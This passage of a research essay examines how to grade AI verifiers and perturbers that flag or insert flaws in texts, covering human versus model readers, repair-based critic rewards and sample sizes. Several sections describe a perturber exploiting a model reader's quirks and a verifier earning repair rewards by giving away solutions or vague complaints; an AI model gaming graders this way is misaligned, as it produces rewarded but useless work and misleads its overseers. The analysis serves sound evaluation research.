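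An omission is also one of the easier flaws to isolate in such a test, because the grader can delete one fact and leave the rest of the note unchanged. Removing spin usually means rewriting the text.

### Readers who notice the flaw

Some readers will notice that a drug summary has no section on serious risks. If they would also notice this at home, their caution is part of the real effect, and the grader should count it. But a test question such as "How safe is this drug?" might distort the result by reminding people that they have read almost nothing about safety. The grader should therefore ask for the decision first and ask about beliefs afterwards. As a similar precaution, Xu, Dash and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with the topic only after they had seen the search page.

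Excluding readers who say they noticed something wrong makes the flaw look worse, because it removes the most careful readers from the group that saw the flawed text. Suppose 200 people read the flawed summary, 60 notice the gap and refuse the drug, and 100 of the other 140 accept it. The acceptance rate is 50%, but excluding the 60 would raise it to 71%. The other group would lose no readers this way, because its summary has no gap to notice.

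People who drop out can cause the same problem. In the trials of health news, 224 people logged on but didn't assess their story, and the system gave those stories to other people. If a dull, cautious story loses more readers than an exciting one, the people left in the two groups are no longer alike. A grader should compare the two versions' dropout rates before trusting the difference in their results.

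### Artificial stakes

Participants in the search experiment earned $1 for a task that typically took under five minutes, and they couldn't click on any of the results. People choosing a treatment for themselves might read more carefully, look for other information or talk to a doctor, in which case the test would exaggerate the harm. But they might also be in pain, frightened or in a hurry, and choose worse than a calm participant would.

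Paying readers a bonus for good choices gives them a reason to concentrate, and telling them the payoffs, as Hullman and colleagues recommend, makes clear what a good choice is. Neither recreates the worry of an actual illness or the chance to ask someone else.

Even when a grader measures what people really do, the first observable step may be a poor guide to the last. On the car marketplace, the balanced summary with an AI label led to the most appointments but the fewest purchases. If the researchers had measured only appointments, they would have concluded that this summary was the best at selling cars.

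It would be unethical to test the worst flaws with real stakes, for example by deleting a liver warning and waiting to see which patients take the drug. Graders can therefore observe real behaviour mainly for flaws that do little damage. For severe flaws, they have to ask participants to make hypothetical choices about described patients. Even then, the grader should tell participants afterwards what was wrong with the text, in case they remember it as fact.

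### Versions that differ in more than the flaw

The product-review experiment compared a customer's own words with a model's summary. The summary differed in tone, but it was probably also shorter and tidier, and people may like a product more just because its description is easier to read. A fairer test would compare two summaries of the same length by the same model, one faithful to the review and one slanted.

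When a text has several possible flaws, as the health news stories did, the grader can test them separately by making four versions:

| | Neutral wording | Slanted wording |
|---|---|---|
| With cautions | Sound version | Slant only |
| Without cautions | Omission only | Both flaws |

Comparing the two versions in the top row gives the effect of the slant when the cautions are present, and comparing the two in the first column gives the effect of omitting the cautions from a neutral story. The fourth version, which has both flaws, shows whether they do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, the slant might do harm only when the cautions are missing, because readers who see the cautions might discount the slanted wording.

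Even a single deletion also shortens the text, and any smoothing around the gap may alter the tone. The grader can check whether these changes affect readers by making a harmless edit of the same kind, such as deleting the manufacturer's name and smoothing over that gap instead. If readers of this third version also make worse choices than readers of the original, at least some of the apparent effect comes from the editing.

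## Using model readers in place of people

A language model can read both versions of the drug summary thousands of times. It keeps no memory between runs, so the same model can read the sound version and then the flawed one without the first reading affecting the second. No patient is harmed when it recommends the drug to a man with liver disease, so a grader can test flaws that would be too dangerous to try on real patients. A training game also needs grades for thousands of flaws, and recruiting 400 people for each would be impractical.

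The drawback is that a flaw might mislead a model but not a person, or the reverse. This matters less when the actual reader is a model. Language models now draft notes for hospital records and also summarise records that contain such notes, so a model can base its summary on another model's mistake.

### A doubtful diagnosis in a hospital record

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied a mistake of this kind in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. A doctor might write that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, and mention it only because the patient keeps asking. A model drafting the next note could present the cancer's return as a diagnosis that the doctors are still considering.

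The researchers looked for diagnoses that did not appear in the records of 300 hospital admissions. For each test, a model made a control version by rewriting one passage of the record without changing its meaning. The model then added one of the absent diagnoses to the rewritten passage as an unconfirmed possibility. Both versions contain the rewritten passage, so the rewriting can't explain a difference between them.

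A second model, the reader, wrote part of the discharge summary from each version. An evaluating model compared the two summaries in random order and recorded whether each gave the diagnosis as confirmed, gave it as possible, or left it out. The flaw "propagates" if the diagnosis appears only in the summary of the flawed record:

propagation rate = (1/n) × Σ m(flawed) × [1 − m(control)]

Here n is the number of pairs, and m is 1 if a summary mentions the diagnosis (as confirmed or possible) and 0 if it doesn't. Each pair therefore adds 1 to the sum when the flaw propagates and 0 otherwise.

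| Test | Diagnoses related to the main one | Unrelated diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Main reader, second evaluating model | 23.8% | 15.6% |
| Main reader, flaws written by another model | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Five other readers | 5.8% to 31.2% | 2.5% to 23.9% |

"Related" diagnoses, which often accompany the patient's main diagnosis, propagated more often, but the difference could be due to chance. The summaries almost always listed the diagnosis as possible, as the record did. The other model's flaws probably propagated less because they were shorter, typically adding 5 or 6 words instead of 16.

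The choice of reader made a large difference. For related diagnoses, the rate was more than five times as high with one reader as with another. The two readers that wrote the most accurate summaries of the original records also passed on the most false diagnoses, perhaps because they missed less. They were instructed to report a possible diagnosis as possible, so in a sense they did the task well.

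The formula also has a weakness, because it counts changes in only one direction. If a reader randomly mentions a common diagnosis in 10% of its summaries, whatever the record contains, the formula gives a propagation rate of 10% × 90% = 9%, even though the flaw has no effect. Subtracting the share of control summaries that mention the diagnosis from the share of summaries of flawed records that do would correctly give zero. Chance mentions were probably rare in this study, since the researchers chose diagnoses that seemed to be absent from the record, but a grader using the method for other flaws should use the subtraction instead.

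General quality scores did not reveal the flaws. Across all readers and measures, only 2 of 70 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. The grader has to ask about the specific diagnosis, which a training system can do because it has a record of what the perturber inserted.

A clinician on the research team checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the flawed records, and agreed with the evaluating model on 22 of them. But the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 insertions to be real flaws, and considered most of the others reasonable given the record. The researchers had searched each record for the diagnosis's official name and some synonyms, so they could miss a condition a doctor had described in other words.

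Seven of the 14 real flaws propagated, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers chose half of the 24 pairs because the model had recorded propagation, so this doesn't mean that half of all real flaws propagate. The clinician found ten propagations in total, so about three seem to have come from insertions that weren't flaws. A grader who relied on propagation alone would have rewarded the perturber for those too.

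Repeated reading can also reveal effects too small to notice in one summary. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of a patient's earlier notes until they made up half of the record. The reader's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the same amount of text was copied from the notes. A single summary's rating varies by about twice that much from run to run, but the difference was clear when the researchers averaged over hundreds of records. The harm was non-local because it didn't depend on any one inserted summary being wrong.

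### When people and models prefer different reports

The stock-picking experiment described earlier gave people and models the same reports to read. For the end-of-day reports, their accuracy was as follows:

| Reader | Journalists' report | Generated, stocks chosen from trading data | Generated, stocks chosen by journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.6% | 55.6% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.6% | 54.4% | 58.3% |
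| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 56.9% | 55.2% |
| Person A | 47.6% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Person B | 50.8% | 49.4% | 53.5% |
| Person C | 42.2% | 75.0% | 54.2% |

Suppose a grader treats the journalists' report as the sound version and the report in the last column as the flawed one. The flaw then lowers accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points with model readers but raises it by 3 to 12 points with human readers.

For the morning reports, all six readers did best with a generated version. A grader who had compared people and models only on the morning reports might have trusted the models on the end-of-day reports too.

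These results could easily be due to chance. The experiment covered only 30 days. On average, the three people made fewer than four trades per report, so each percentage is based on roughly a hundred trades. Stocks picked on the same day also tend to rise and fall together.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless propose using model investors as the standard readers in such tests. They argue that results from people are hard to reproduce because people differ in expertise, biases and willingness to take risks, while a model with its randomness turned off gives the same answer each time. This consistency would help researchers compare results, but the model could be wrong every time. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that models may not decide as experienced investors do. Their proposal makes sense for reports that trading programs will read, but for reports written for people, researchers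 would first have to show that models and people respond alike.

### How well models reproduce experiments on people

Spin allows a more direct comparison. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (*Caught in the Web of Words*, 2025) gave 22 models the same 30 pairs of cancer abstracts, and asked the same questions, that Boutron and colleagues had used to test clinicians. Spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment's benefit by an average of 3.38 points out of 10, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. The effect was larger in all 22 models than in the clinicians.

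Even the models that detected spin well when asked to were swayed by it more than the clinicians were. But when the prompt told the models to first decide whether an abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment, the average shift fell to 1.14 points. The wording of the prompt can therefore change the measured effect of a flaw threefold. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

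Models can also react too weakly. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used data from the website Upworthy, which had tested different headlines on its visitors. The models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people. A grader therefore can't correct model readers by always scaling their reactions by the same factor.

Larger comparisons have had mixed results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace experimental participants with models. In 70 survey experiments studied by Hewitt and colleagues, the effects on models and people correlated at about 0.85, although the models overestimated the effects. Cui and colleagues repeated 156 experiments with models, which reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But where the original experiment had found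 no significant effect, models produced one in up to 83% of cases. If model readers do the same with edited documents, a perturber will often earn rewards for harmless edits.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) similarly found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in a survey experiment but did not consistently reproduce their size.

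A model that gives realistic answers can still be a poor guide to a flaw's effect, because the effect is a difference between two sets of answers. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used data from 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages and exercises across 62 countries. They gave three small models each person's profile and asked how that person would respond. On a 100-point scale, the models' answers were off by about 25 points per person, nearly as good as simple regression. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the error of regression. Across countries, the realism of the answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the estimated effects (a correlation of 0.10).

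When the models were given examples of how similar people had answered, their individual answers became more accurate overall, but their estimates of the effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. The errors were largest for behaviour. Belief in climate change and action on it had a correlation of 0.11 in the human data but 0.39 in one model's answers. The model seems to have answered as if people who are persuaded will also act. This is a serious problem for an outcome test, which is supposed to measure decisions.

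Models are also more patient than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models, all playing customers dealing with the same AI agent. The models were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and rated the agent too highly. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably score higher. A model reader might likewise finish a badly organised leaflet that most patients would put down.

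A model's background knowledge can hide the effect of an omission. If the drug is real, the model may have learned in training that it can damage the liver, and advise against taking it whether or not the summary mentions this. The deletion then looks harmless, although most patients don't know about the risk. A grader can partly avoid this problem by giving the drug an invented name, as the researchers did in the health news trials.

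### Correcting model readers with a human sample

Persson and colleagues suggest treating a model's answer as a surrogate, much as a drug trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. To test flawed text this way, the grader would give some documents to both people and models and learn to predict a person's answer from the model's. The grader would then use that relationship to estimate people's answers about other documents from the models' answers. In the Upworthy data, a flexible version of this method closed the gap between the effect found with models and the effect found with people.

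The method relies on two conditions. Surrogacy requires that, once the grader knows the model's answer and the person's background, knowing which version the person read does not improve the prediction of their answer. Comparability requires that the relationship between human and model answers be the same for the new documents as for the ones people have read.

Surrogacy could easily fail for the stroke leaflet. A model may read the table on the back as carefully as the opening line and give the same answer for both versions, while people's answers differ between versions because some stop reading at "halves the risk". No conversion of the model's answers could then recover the difference between the human answers.

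Randomness in the model's answers is easier to deal with. Under some simplifying assumptions, including a straight-line relationship between model and human answers, it shrinks the estimated effect to a fraction R of its true size:

R = V / (V + σ²/K)

V is the variance of the model's average answers across the two versions for similar readers, σ² is the variance of its repeated answers to the same text, and K is the number of answers the grader averages for each reader. If V and σ² are equal, one answer per reader recovers 50% of the effect, five recover 83%, and ten recover 91%.

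A grader who only needs the average effect of many flaws can use a simpler correction, one of several that Hullman, Broska and colleagues describe. Applied to flaws, it is:

corrected average = models' average for all flaws − (models' average for the checked flaws − people's average for the checked flaws)

Suppose the average effect of 1,000 flaws, estimated with model readers, is 3.0 points. The grader picks 50 of the flaws at random and tests them on people. For those 50, the average effect is 0.8 points with people and 3.2 with model readers. The corrected average for all 1,000 is 3.0 − (3.2 − 0.8) = 0.6 points. The correction works even if the models are inaccurate, as long as the random sample is large enough to estimate their average error well.

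It also doesn't correct the grade of any particular flaw, and a training game rewards flaws one at a time. Adding model readers reduces the need for people only slightly. In a study of moral dilemmas by Broska and colleagues, adding 100,000 model decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

### What a perturber learns from a model reader

The danger is greater in training, because the perturber can learn what changes the model reader's decisions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with an AI assistant trained on conversations with a model that played the user. The assistant's reward rose during training, but in a study with 283 people it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance.

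Switching to a simulated user fine-tuned on messages from real people produced an assistant with a 58.1% win rate. Using a larger model to play the user did not help in the automated tests.

A perturber could exploit a model reader in a similar way. Suppose the reader tends to refuse any drug whose summary includes the word "toxicity". The perturber could earn a reward by changing "no signs of harm" to "no signs of toxicity", even though this change would probably worry few patients. A verifier that sensibly ignored it would lose a point.

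Model readers can also lead us to underestimate a flaw's effect on people. If the perturber moves a warning from page one to page eight, many patients will never reach it, but a model may read page eight as carefully as page one. The perturber then gets no reward and stops producing such flaws. More readings would reduce the effect of chance, but they wouldn't correct a bias that affects every reading.

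The remedy is to keep testing a sample of the perturber's latest flaws on people, because the flaws change as the perturber learns. A random sample shows the model reader's average error. The grader can also test some of the flaws that earned the highest rewards, since those are the most likely to have exploited the model reader, but should leave these extra tests out of the average.

Persson and colleagues provide a test for surrogacy that a grader could use on this sample. For each version, the grader compares people's average answer with the average predicted from the model readers' answers. A clear gap in either version means the prediction can't be trusted to give the effect. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because the prediction may work for the flaws in the sample but fail for new ones the perturber invents. The researchers conclude that new interventions still need to be tested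 on people.

Between these checks, the grader can use a different model, kept out of training, as a second reader. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when they talked to the simulated user fine-tuned on human messages. This showed a possible problem without any new human participants. If a flaw sways only the reader that the perturber trained against, the grader should test it on people before rewarding it.

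## Grading the verifier's report by whether acting on it repairs the work

Using the sound and flawed versions of a work shows how much harm the flaw does, but not whether the verifier found it. A report on a non-local flaw can't quote a faulty passage, so a grader can instead compare the report with a description of the flaw. Alternatively, in a repair test, someone revises the work as the report advises and the grader checks whether the harm is gone.

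### Comparing the report with a description of the flaw

OpenAI used descriptions of bugs to train CriticGPT, a model that criticised code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers then read several critiques of the altered code and rated from 1 to 7 whether each had pointed out the described bug.

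Raters agreed more on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained only on unaltered code, for which raters had no description, did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect the raters' disagreements about those critiques made the training signal too noisy.

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the inserted bug but also to include invented ones, so raters had to record the invented bugs separately. With this method, CriticGPT also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

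Language models can now do the matching. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has three model judges decide whether a code review identified a known defect, because scores based on similar wording reward superficial overlap. The best systems found about a third of the defects.

Matching works well when there is one obvious way to state the flaw. In the tutoring study, the perturber might describe the flaw as the lack of a comparison group of equally motivated pupils. One verifier might report that the researchers should have assigned pupils at random, another that motivation could explain the gain, and a third that the conclusion is too strong. All three have arguably found the flaw, but a strict rater could reject any of them, and a lenient rater might accept a vague complaint. We can't judge from CriticGPT's results how serious this problem is, because its code samples were short and McAleese and colleagues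 did not investigate bugs spread over many lines.

A report can also match the description without being much use. McAleese and colleagues tested usefulness more directly by having contractors read critiques of two solutions to a hard programming problem and pick the solution that passed the problem's tests. The critiques did not help significantly, apparently because the critic couldn't spot the bugs in such difficult code.

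### How CTRL rewards a successful revision

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a repair test as the reward for training a critic. In its system, CTRL, a generator model writes a program for a contest problem. The critic, which begins as a copy of the same model, reads the program and writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The generator then revises the program, and the critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The generator stays fixed throughout training. Nobody has to decide what the flaw was or whether the critic described it properly, but the reward is only as reliable as the tests.

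The mistakes here are the generator's own, and many of its programs are correct to begin with, so a critic can do harm as well as good. Xie and colleagues describe its effect with two probabilities. One is the chance of fixing wrong work, meaning that a program that failed before the critique passes afterwards. The other is the chance of keeping right work right. Together they determine the result:

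share right after revision = share right before × chance of keeping right work right + share wrong before × chance of fixing wrong work

The table below gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, after one round of criticism. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Critic | Solved | Fixed (share of all programs) | Broken (share of all programs) | Chance of fixing wrong work | Chance of keeping right work right |
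|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – | – |
| The generator itself | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 2.5% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% | 5.3% | 74% |
| CTRL before reinforcement learning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 3.8% | 62% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 5.1% | 89% |

The trained critic fixed slightly fewer programs than GPT-4o, but did better overall because it broke fewer than half as many. After three rounds of criticism and revision, the share solved rose to 15.15%.

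On CodeContests, 92% of the programs are wrong at the start, so a verifier that breaks correct work does little damage. MBPP+ is an easier set of problems, and the generator solved 77.83% of them unaided. GPT-4o's critiques fixed 3.81% of all programs there but broke 4.18%, a net loss, while CTRL's fixed 2.43% and broke 1.43%. A grader who tested a verifier only on flawed work would not see how much correct work it breaks.

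### Why the reward is noisy

A repair test rewards the critic for what another model does next. A precise critique of a very hard problem may earn 0 because the generator still can't solve it, and a useless critique may earn 1 if the problem is easy. The generator also revises differently each time, so the same critique can lead to a successful repair on one attempt and a failed one on another.

Xie and colleagues first tried a common remedy, training a second network to predict each critique's reward and judging the critique against that prediction. The predictions were unstable because a critique's success depends on several qualities at once, such as accuracy and completeness, and the network could not separate their effects on the reward.

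They then compared critiques of the same program with one another. For each program, the critic writes eight critiques, the generator makes one revision from each, and the training procedure scores critique i as

advantage of critique i = (reward of critique i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight revisions pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful critiques score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and that program provides no training signal for the critic. The comparison therefore removes differences in difficulty between problems.

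If a critique is graded on a single revision, its reward depends partly on luck. A critique that leads to a correct program 30% of the time looks like a failure the other 70%. Averaging the reward over several revisions per critique reduces this noise. For that critique, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.46 with one revision and 0.16 with eight.

### Rewarding a correct verdict as well

A critic can judge work accurately and still be little help in repairing it. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a critic on examples with accurate verdicts and tested it on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% when the model that wrote the solutions judged them. But revising the solutions with the critic's advice raised their accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict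 through bad reasoning, or located the mistake without explaining how to fix it.

Rewarding only successful repairs causes the opposite problem. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three such rewards on school mathematics problems:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise
- the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

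The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. It broke fewer right answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. Their similar effects are unsurprising, because the original answer is already set when the critic writes, so subtracting its score can't change which critique of it earns the most. The third reward made the critic too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but didn't break noticeably fewer right ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

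A likely reason is that a repair reward often gives good and bad verdicts the same score. If the generator can rarely fix a wrong solution, the critic earns 0 nearly every time, whether it correctly rejects the solution or approves it. If the generator ignores a false complaint about a correct solution, the critic still earns 1.

*RefCritic* and *Critique-RL* therefore also pay the critic for its verdict. In *RefCritic*, the reward is

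reward = verdict score + λ × repair score

The verdict score is 1 if the critic is right about whether the solution is correct, and 0 otherwise. The repair score is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer, but it counts only if the solution was wrong and the critic rejected it. The repair score is multiplied by a weight λ and added to the verdict score. With λ = 1, a critic that rightly rejects a solution earns 1 if no revision succeeds and 1.375 if three of the eight do.

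This formula slightly favours rejection, since only a rejection can receive the repair score. If half of the revisions of wrong solutions succeed, a critic that maximises its expected reward should reject any solution to which it assigns more than a 40% chance of being wrong. A game using the formula would need enough correct solutions or a large enough penalty for false alarms to offset this.

Tang and colleagues trained first on verdicts alone, because generating eight revisions for every critique takes a lot of computation, and then added the repair score. To test what the score contributed, they continued training another copy on verdicts alone for the same time. On AIME 2025, accuracy after revision was 21.2% with the repair score and 19.6% without it. On a set of olympiad problems, it was 55.7% with the score and 53.6% without it. With a stronger model, accuracy rose 1.2 points on AIME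 2025 after they added the repair score but fell slightly on the other two sets, so the benefit may be small when the generator is already good at correcting itself.

Critique-RL also starts by training the critic to give correct verdicts. Its second stage rewards both correct revisions and correct verdicts, and penalises the critic for moving too far from what it learned in the first stage. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a small model solved 36.9% unaided, 46.1% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 48.6% with the Critique-RL critic. The critics differed more in their verdicts, which were correct 69.3% of the time for CTRL's method and 82.8% for Critique-RL. When Xi, Huang and colleagues removed the parts of the second stage that protect the verdicts, the share of problems solved fell to 47.3%.

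A perturber game needs the verdict reward for another reason. When a verifier correctly finds nothing wrong with a sound version, there is nothing to repair, so a repair test alone can't reward that judgement.

### Repair tests without right answers

Most written work has no tests to run. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model judge in its method, RCO. The generator makes five revisions from each critique, and the judge compares each revision with the original twice, once in each order, because judges can favour whichever text comes first. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The critique's reward is the average of the ten scores.

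RCO has no reward for a correct verdict. Its tasks include dialogue and summaries, where an answer is not simply right or wrong and a critic can nearly always suggest an improvement. (Critique-RL also has a version for summaries, in which the critic predicts the score that a separate model will give the original and earns more the closer it gets.)

Yu, Xiang and colleagues also had the same judge compare critiques directly, and trained other critics on those preferences. Across five tasks, a small critic scored 70.8 out of 100 before training, 72.3 after training on those preferences and 81.1 with RCO. The two methods used different training formulas and different numbers of judgements, so the type of preference may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that the judge identified better answers more reliably than better critiques.

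The same method would not work for the drug summary if the judge overlooked the missing liver warning, because the judge would then have no reason to prefer a revision that restored the warning. It might even prefer a shorter, smoother text without it. To find out whether a revision removes the flaw's effect, the grader has to test the revision on readers.

For code in large projects, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) replaces the judge with tests. It turns review comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a program) into tests of whether each comment has been addressed. A coding agent revises the change using an automated reviewer's report, and the reviewer's score is the share of those tests that pass. Only 184 of 410 pull requests remained after conversion and checking. A reviewer gets no credit for finding a different, equally real flaw, because no test covers it.

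### Repairs that would have happened anyway

A second attempt often improves work whatever the report recommends. In the RCO experiments, models that revised their own answers without a separate critic scored 72.6, where 50 would mean that the revisions were no better than the originals. Their gain over 50 was more than two-thirds of the gain with the small RCO critic. In a perturber game, a verifier could write nothing useful, leave the reviser to find the flaw, and still earn most of the reward.

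As controls, the reviser also works with no report and with reports that contain no real information about the flaw. Suppose a reviser with access to the trial data tries to improve the drug summary that omits the liver warning, making 100 attempts under each of five conditions. An attempt succeeds if readers then choose as well as they do with the sound version.

| What the reviser receives | Successful revisions |
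|---|---|
| An instruction to revise | 20 |
| A report on a different drug's summary | 25 |
| "The safety information looks thin" | 60 |
| The verifier's report | 70 |
| The perturber's description of the flaw | 85 |

The vague complaint leads to many repairs because it sends the reviser back to the trial data to look for missing harms. The verifier should not get credit for such a general remark. The last row shows how often the reviser succeeds when it knows exactly what is wrong. A grader can use these results to put the report on a scale from 0 to 1:

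credit = (success with the report − success with the control) / (success with the description − success with the control)

The verifier's report scores (70 − 20) / (85 − 20), or 0.77, against a bare instruction to revise, and (70 − 60) / (85 − 60), or 0.40, against the vague complaint. The second score better measures whether the verifier found the missing warning.

If the reviser rarely succeeds even with the perturber's description, the test can't distinguish good reports from bad ones, and the grader needs a more capable reviser. But a very capable reviser may fix everything without the verifier's report, in which case the report would not improve the result.

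The verifier should also review the sound version, and the reviser should act on that report too. A verifier that lists twenty possible problems may well include the liver warning, but its other nineteen complaints could lead the reviser to fill the sound summary with minor risks and frighten off patients who need the drug.

A verifier can also learn to write reports that suit one particular reviser. CTRL's critic still raised the share of CodeContests problems solved from 20.61% to 23.03% when GPT-4o did the revising. But on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o solved 33.39% with the trained critic's advice and 35.36% with advice from the same model before training. As with model readers, a grader can check for this with a second reviser kept out of training.

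### Reports that supply the answer

A verifier that can't find the bug might still pass a repair test by describing a different program that works. CTRL's instructions forbid direct solutions, but its critic came close to giving them. In one sample critique, the problem is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program adds the number of substrings that meet the first condition to the number that meet the second, so it double-counts any that meet both.

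In the critique, the verifier mentions an overlap but also wrongly claims that the program fails to consider every stretch. It then advises checking each stretch with nested loops. A generator that followed this advice could write a correct but slow program without the verifier or the generator clearly identifying the double counting.

Other evidence suggests that CTRL's generator was often rewriting programs rather than repairing them. Its revised programs averaged 0.31 in similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical code, compared with 0.48 when the generator criticised itself. In the first stage of training, Xie and colleagues had encouraged the critic to recommend starting over when a program failed every test.

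A report that gives away the solution is fine if the aim is to produce working programs, but a verifier is supposed to find the flaw. Tang and colleagues filtered their initial training examples to remove critiques that risked giving away the solution. A grader could also limit the report's length, or pass on only the diagnosis without the suggested changes. For code, the grader could ask the verifier for an input on which the program goes wrong, then run the sound and flawed versions on it. A string with one stretch that meets both conditions would expose the double counting, and a verifier that had only produced a different algorithm might not find such a string.

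Omissions are harder to handle because naming the flaw nearly supplies the repair. If the verifier reports that the summary does not mention liver damage, the reviser knows what to add. The grader should accept that report, since the verifier was supposed to find the omission, but should not accept a complete new summary that happens to mention the liver in place of a report. One way to enforce this is to let the reviser add or change only what the report specifically identifies. That limit would be too strict for a slanted framing, where the right repair may be to rearrange the whole text.

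### Flaws that no revision can fix

Editing the tutoring paper can't give it a comparison group of equally motivated pupils. If a successful repair means a valid estimate of the programme's effect, even a perfect report will get a failing grade, and the verifier will learn to ignore faulty designs.

The grader can instead ask whether the revision stops the flaw from doing harm. A reviser who accepts the report might rewrite the conclusion to say that volunteers got better results but may have been more motivated from the start. The study is still weak, but a head teacher who would have paid for the programme after reading the original might now wait for better evidence. Grading this kind of repair also requires sound papers as a control, because a reviser who makes every conclusion more cautious would pass the test on flawed papers but understate the findings of sound ones.

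Another option is to test the verifier before the study takes place. The perturber would change a plan for a randomised trial of tutoring to let pupils volunteer, and the reviser could restore the random assignment on the verifier's advice. A simulation with a known tutoring effect would then show whether the revised plan recovers that effect.

If the data already exist and no honest rewording would rescue the paper, the right advice is to start again. A reviser can rewrite a short program from scratch but can't repeat a year of teaching, so the grader has to use the verdict instead. *RefCritic* does this when it rewards the critic for correctly rejecting a solution that none of the eight revisions could fix. But a verdict alone doesn't show that the verifier rejected the study for the right reason, so someone still has to read the report and compare it with the flaw.

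## How many trials a grade needs, and what they cost

The invented test of the drug summary used 200 readers per version. A dozen per version would usually be enough to detect the rise from 15% to 65% in wrong choices for the man with liver disease. Detecting the fall from 20% to 10% for the woman in severe pain takes about 196 per version.

### The sample-size formula

These numbers come from a standard formula, which Campbell, Julious and Altman (1995), in *Estimating sample sizes for binary, ordered categorical, and continuous outcomes*, set out for medical trials. If readers choose wrongly at a rate p₁ with the sound version and p₂ with the flawed one, the number of readers each version needs is about

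n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of detecting a nonexistent effect at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting an effect of size p₂ − p₁. The terms in square brackets measure how much readers' choices vary by chance.

| Wrong choices, sound and flawed | Readers per version | Cost at $2 per decision |
|---|---|---|
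| 52% and 84% | 30 | $120 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | $1,160 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | $4,360 |

The effect in the first row is the gap from the product-review experiment, with every intention to buy counted as a mistake. Few flaws will have an effect that large. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of readers needed, so the trial in the last row costs much more than the one in the middle row.

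The assumed price of $2 is twice what each participant in the search experiment received, because a grader would also have to pay for recruitment and perhaps for longer reading. At $2, testing 1,000 flaws of the middle size costs $1.16 million.

Even then the grader learns little about severity. With 290 readers per version, a measured difference of 10 points has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. Measuring it to within 2 points would take about 3,550 readers per version and cost $14,200 for one flaw.

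### False acceptances

Suppose a perturber produces 1,000 edits, of which 200 raise the rate of wrong choices from 20% to 30% and 800 have no effect. A grader tests each edit with 290 readers per version. The test detects 80% of the harmful edits, or 160, and wrongly accepts 5% of the harmless ones, or 40. So one in five accepted edits is harmless, even though the test's false positive rate is only 5%.

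(The formula assumes a two-sided test, which counts a difference in either direction. In about half of the 40 cases, readers will appear to do better with the edited version. A grader who accepts only edits that seem to do harm will therefore accept about 20 harmless ones.)

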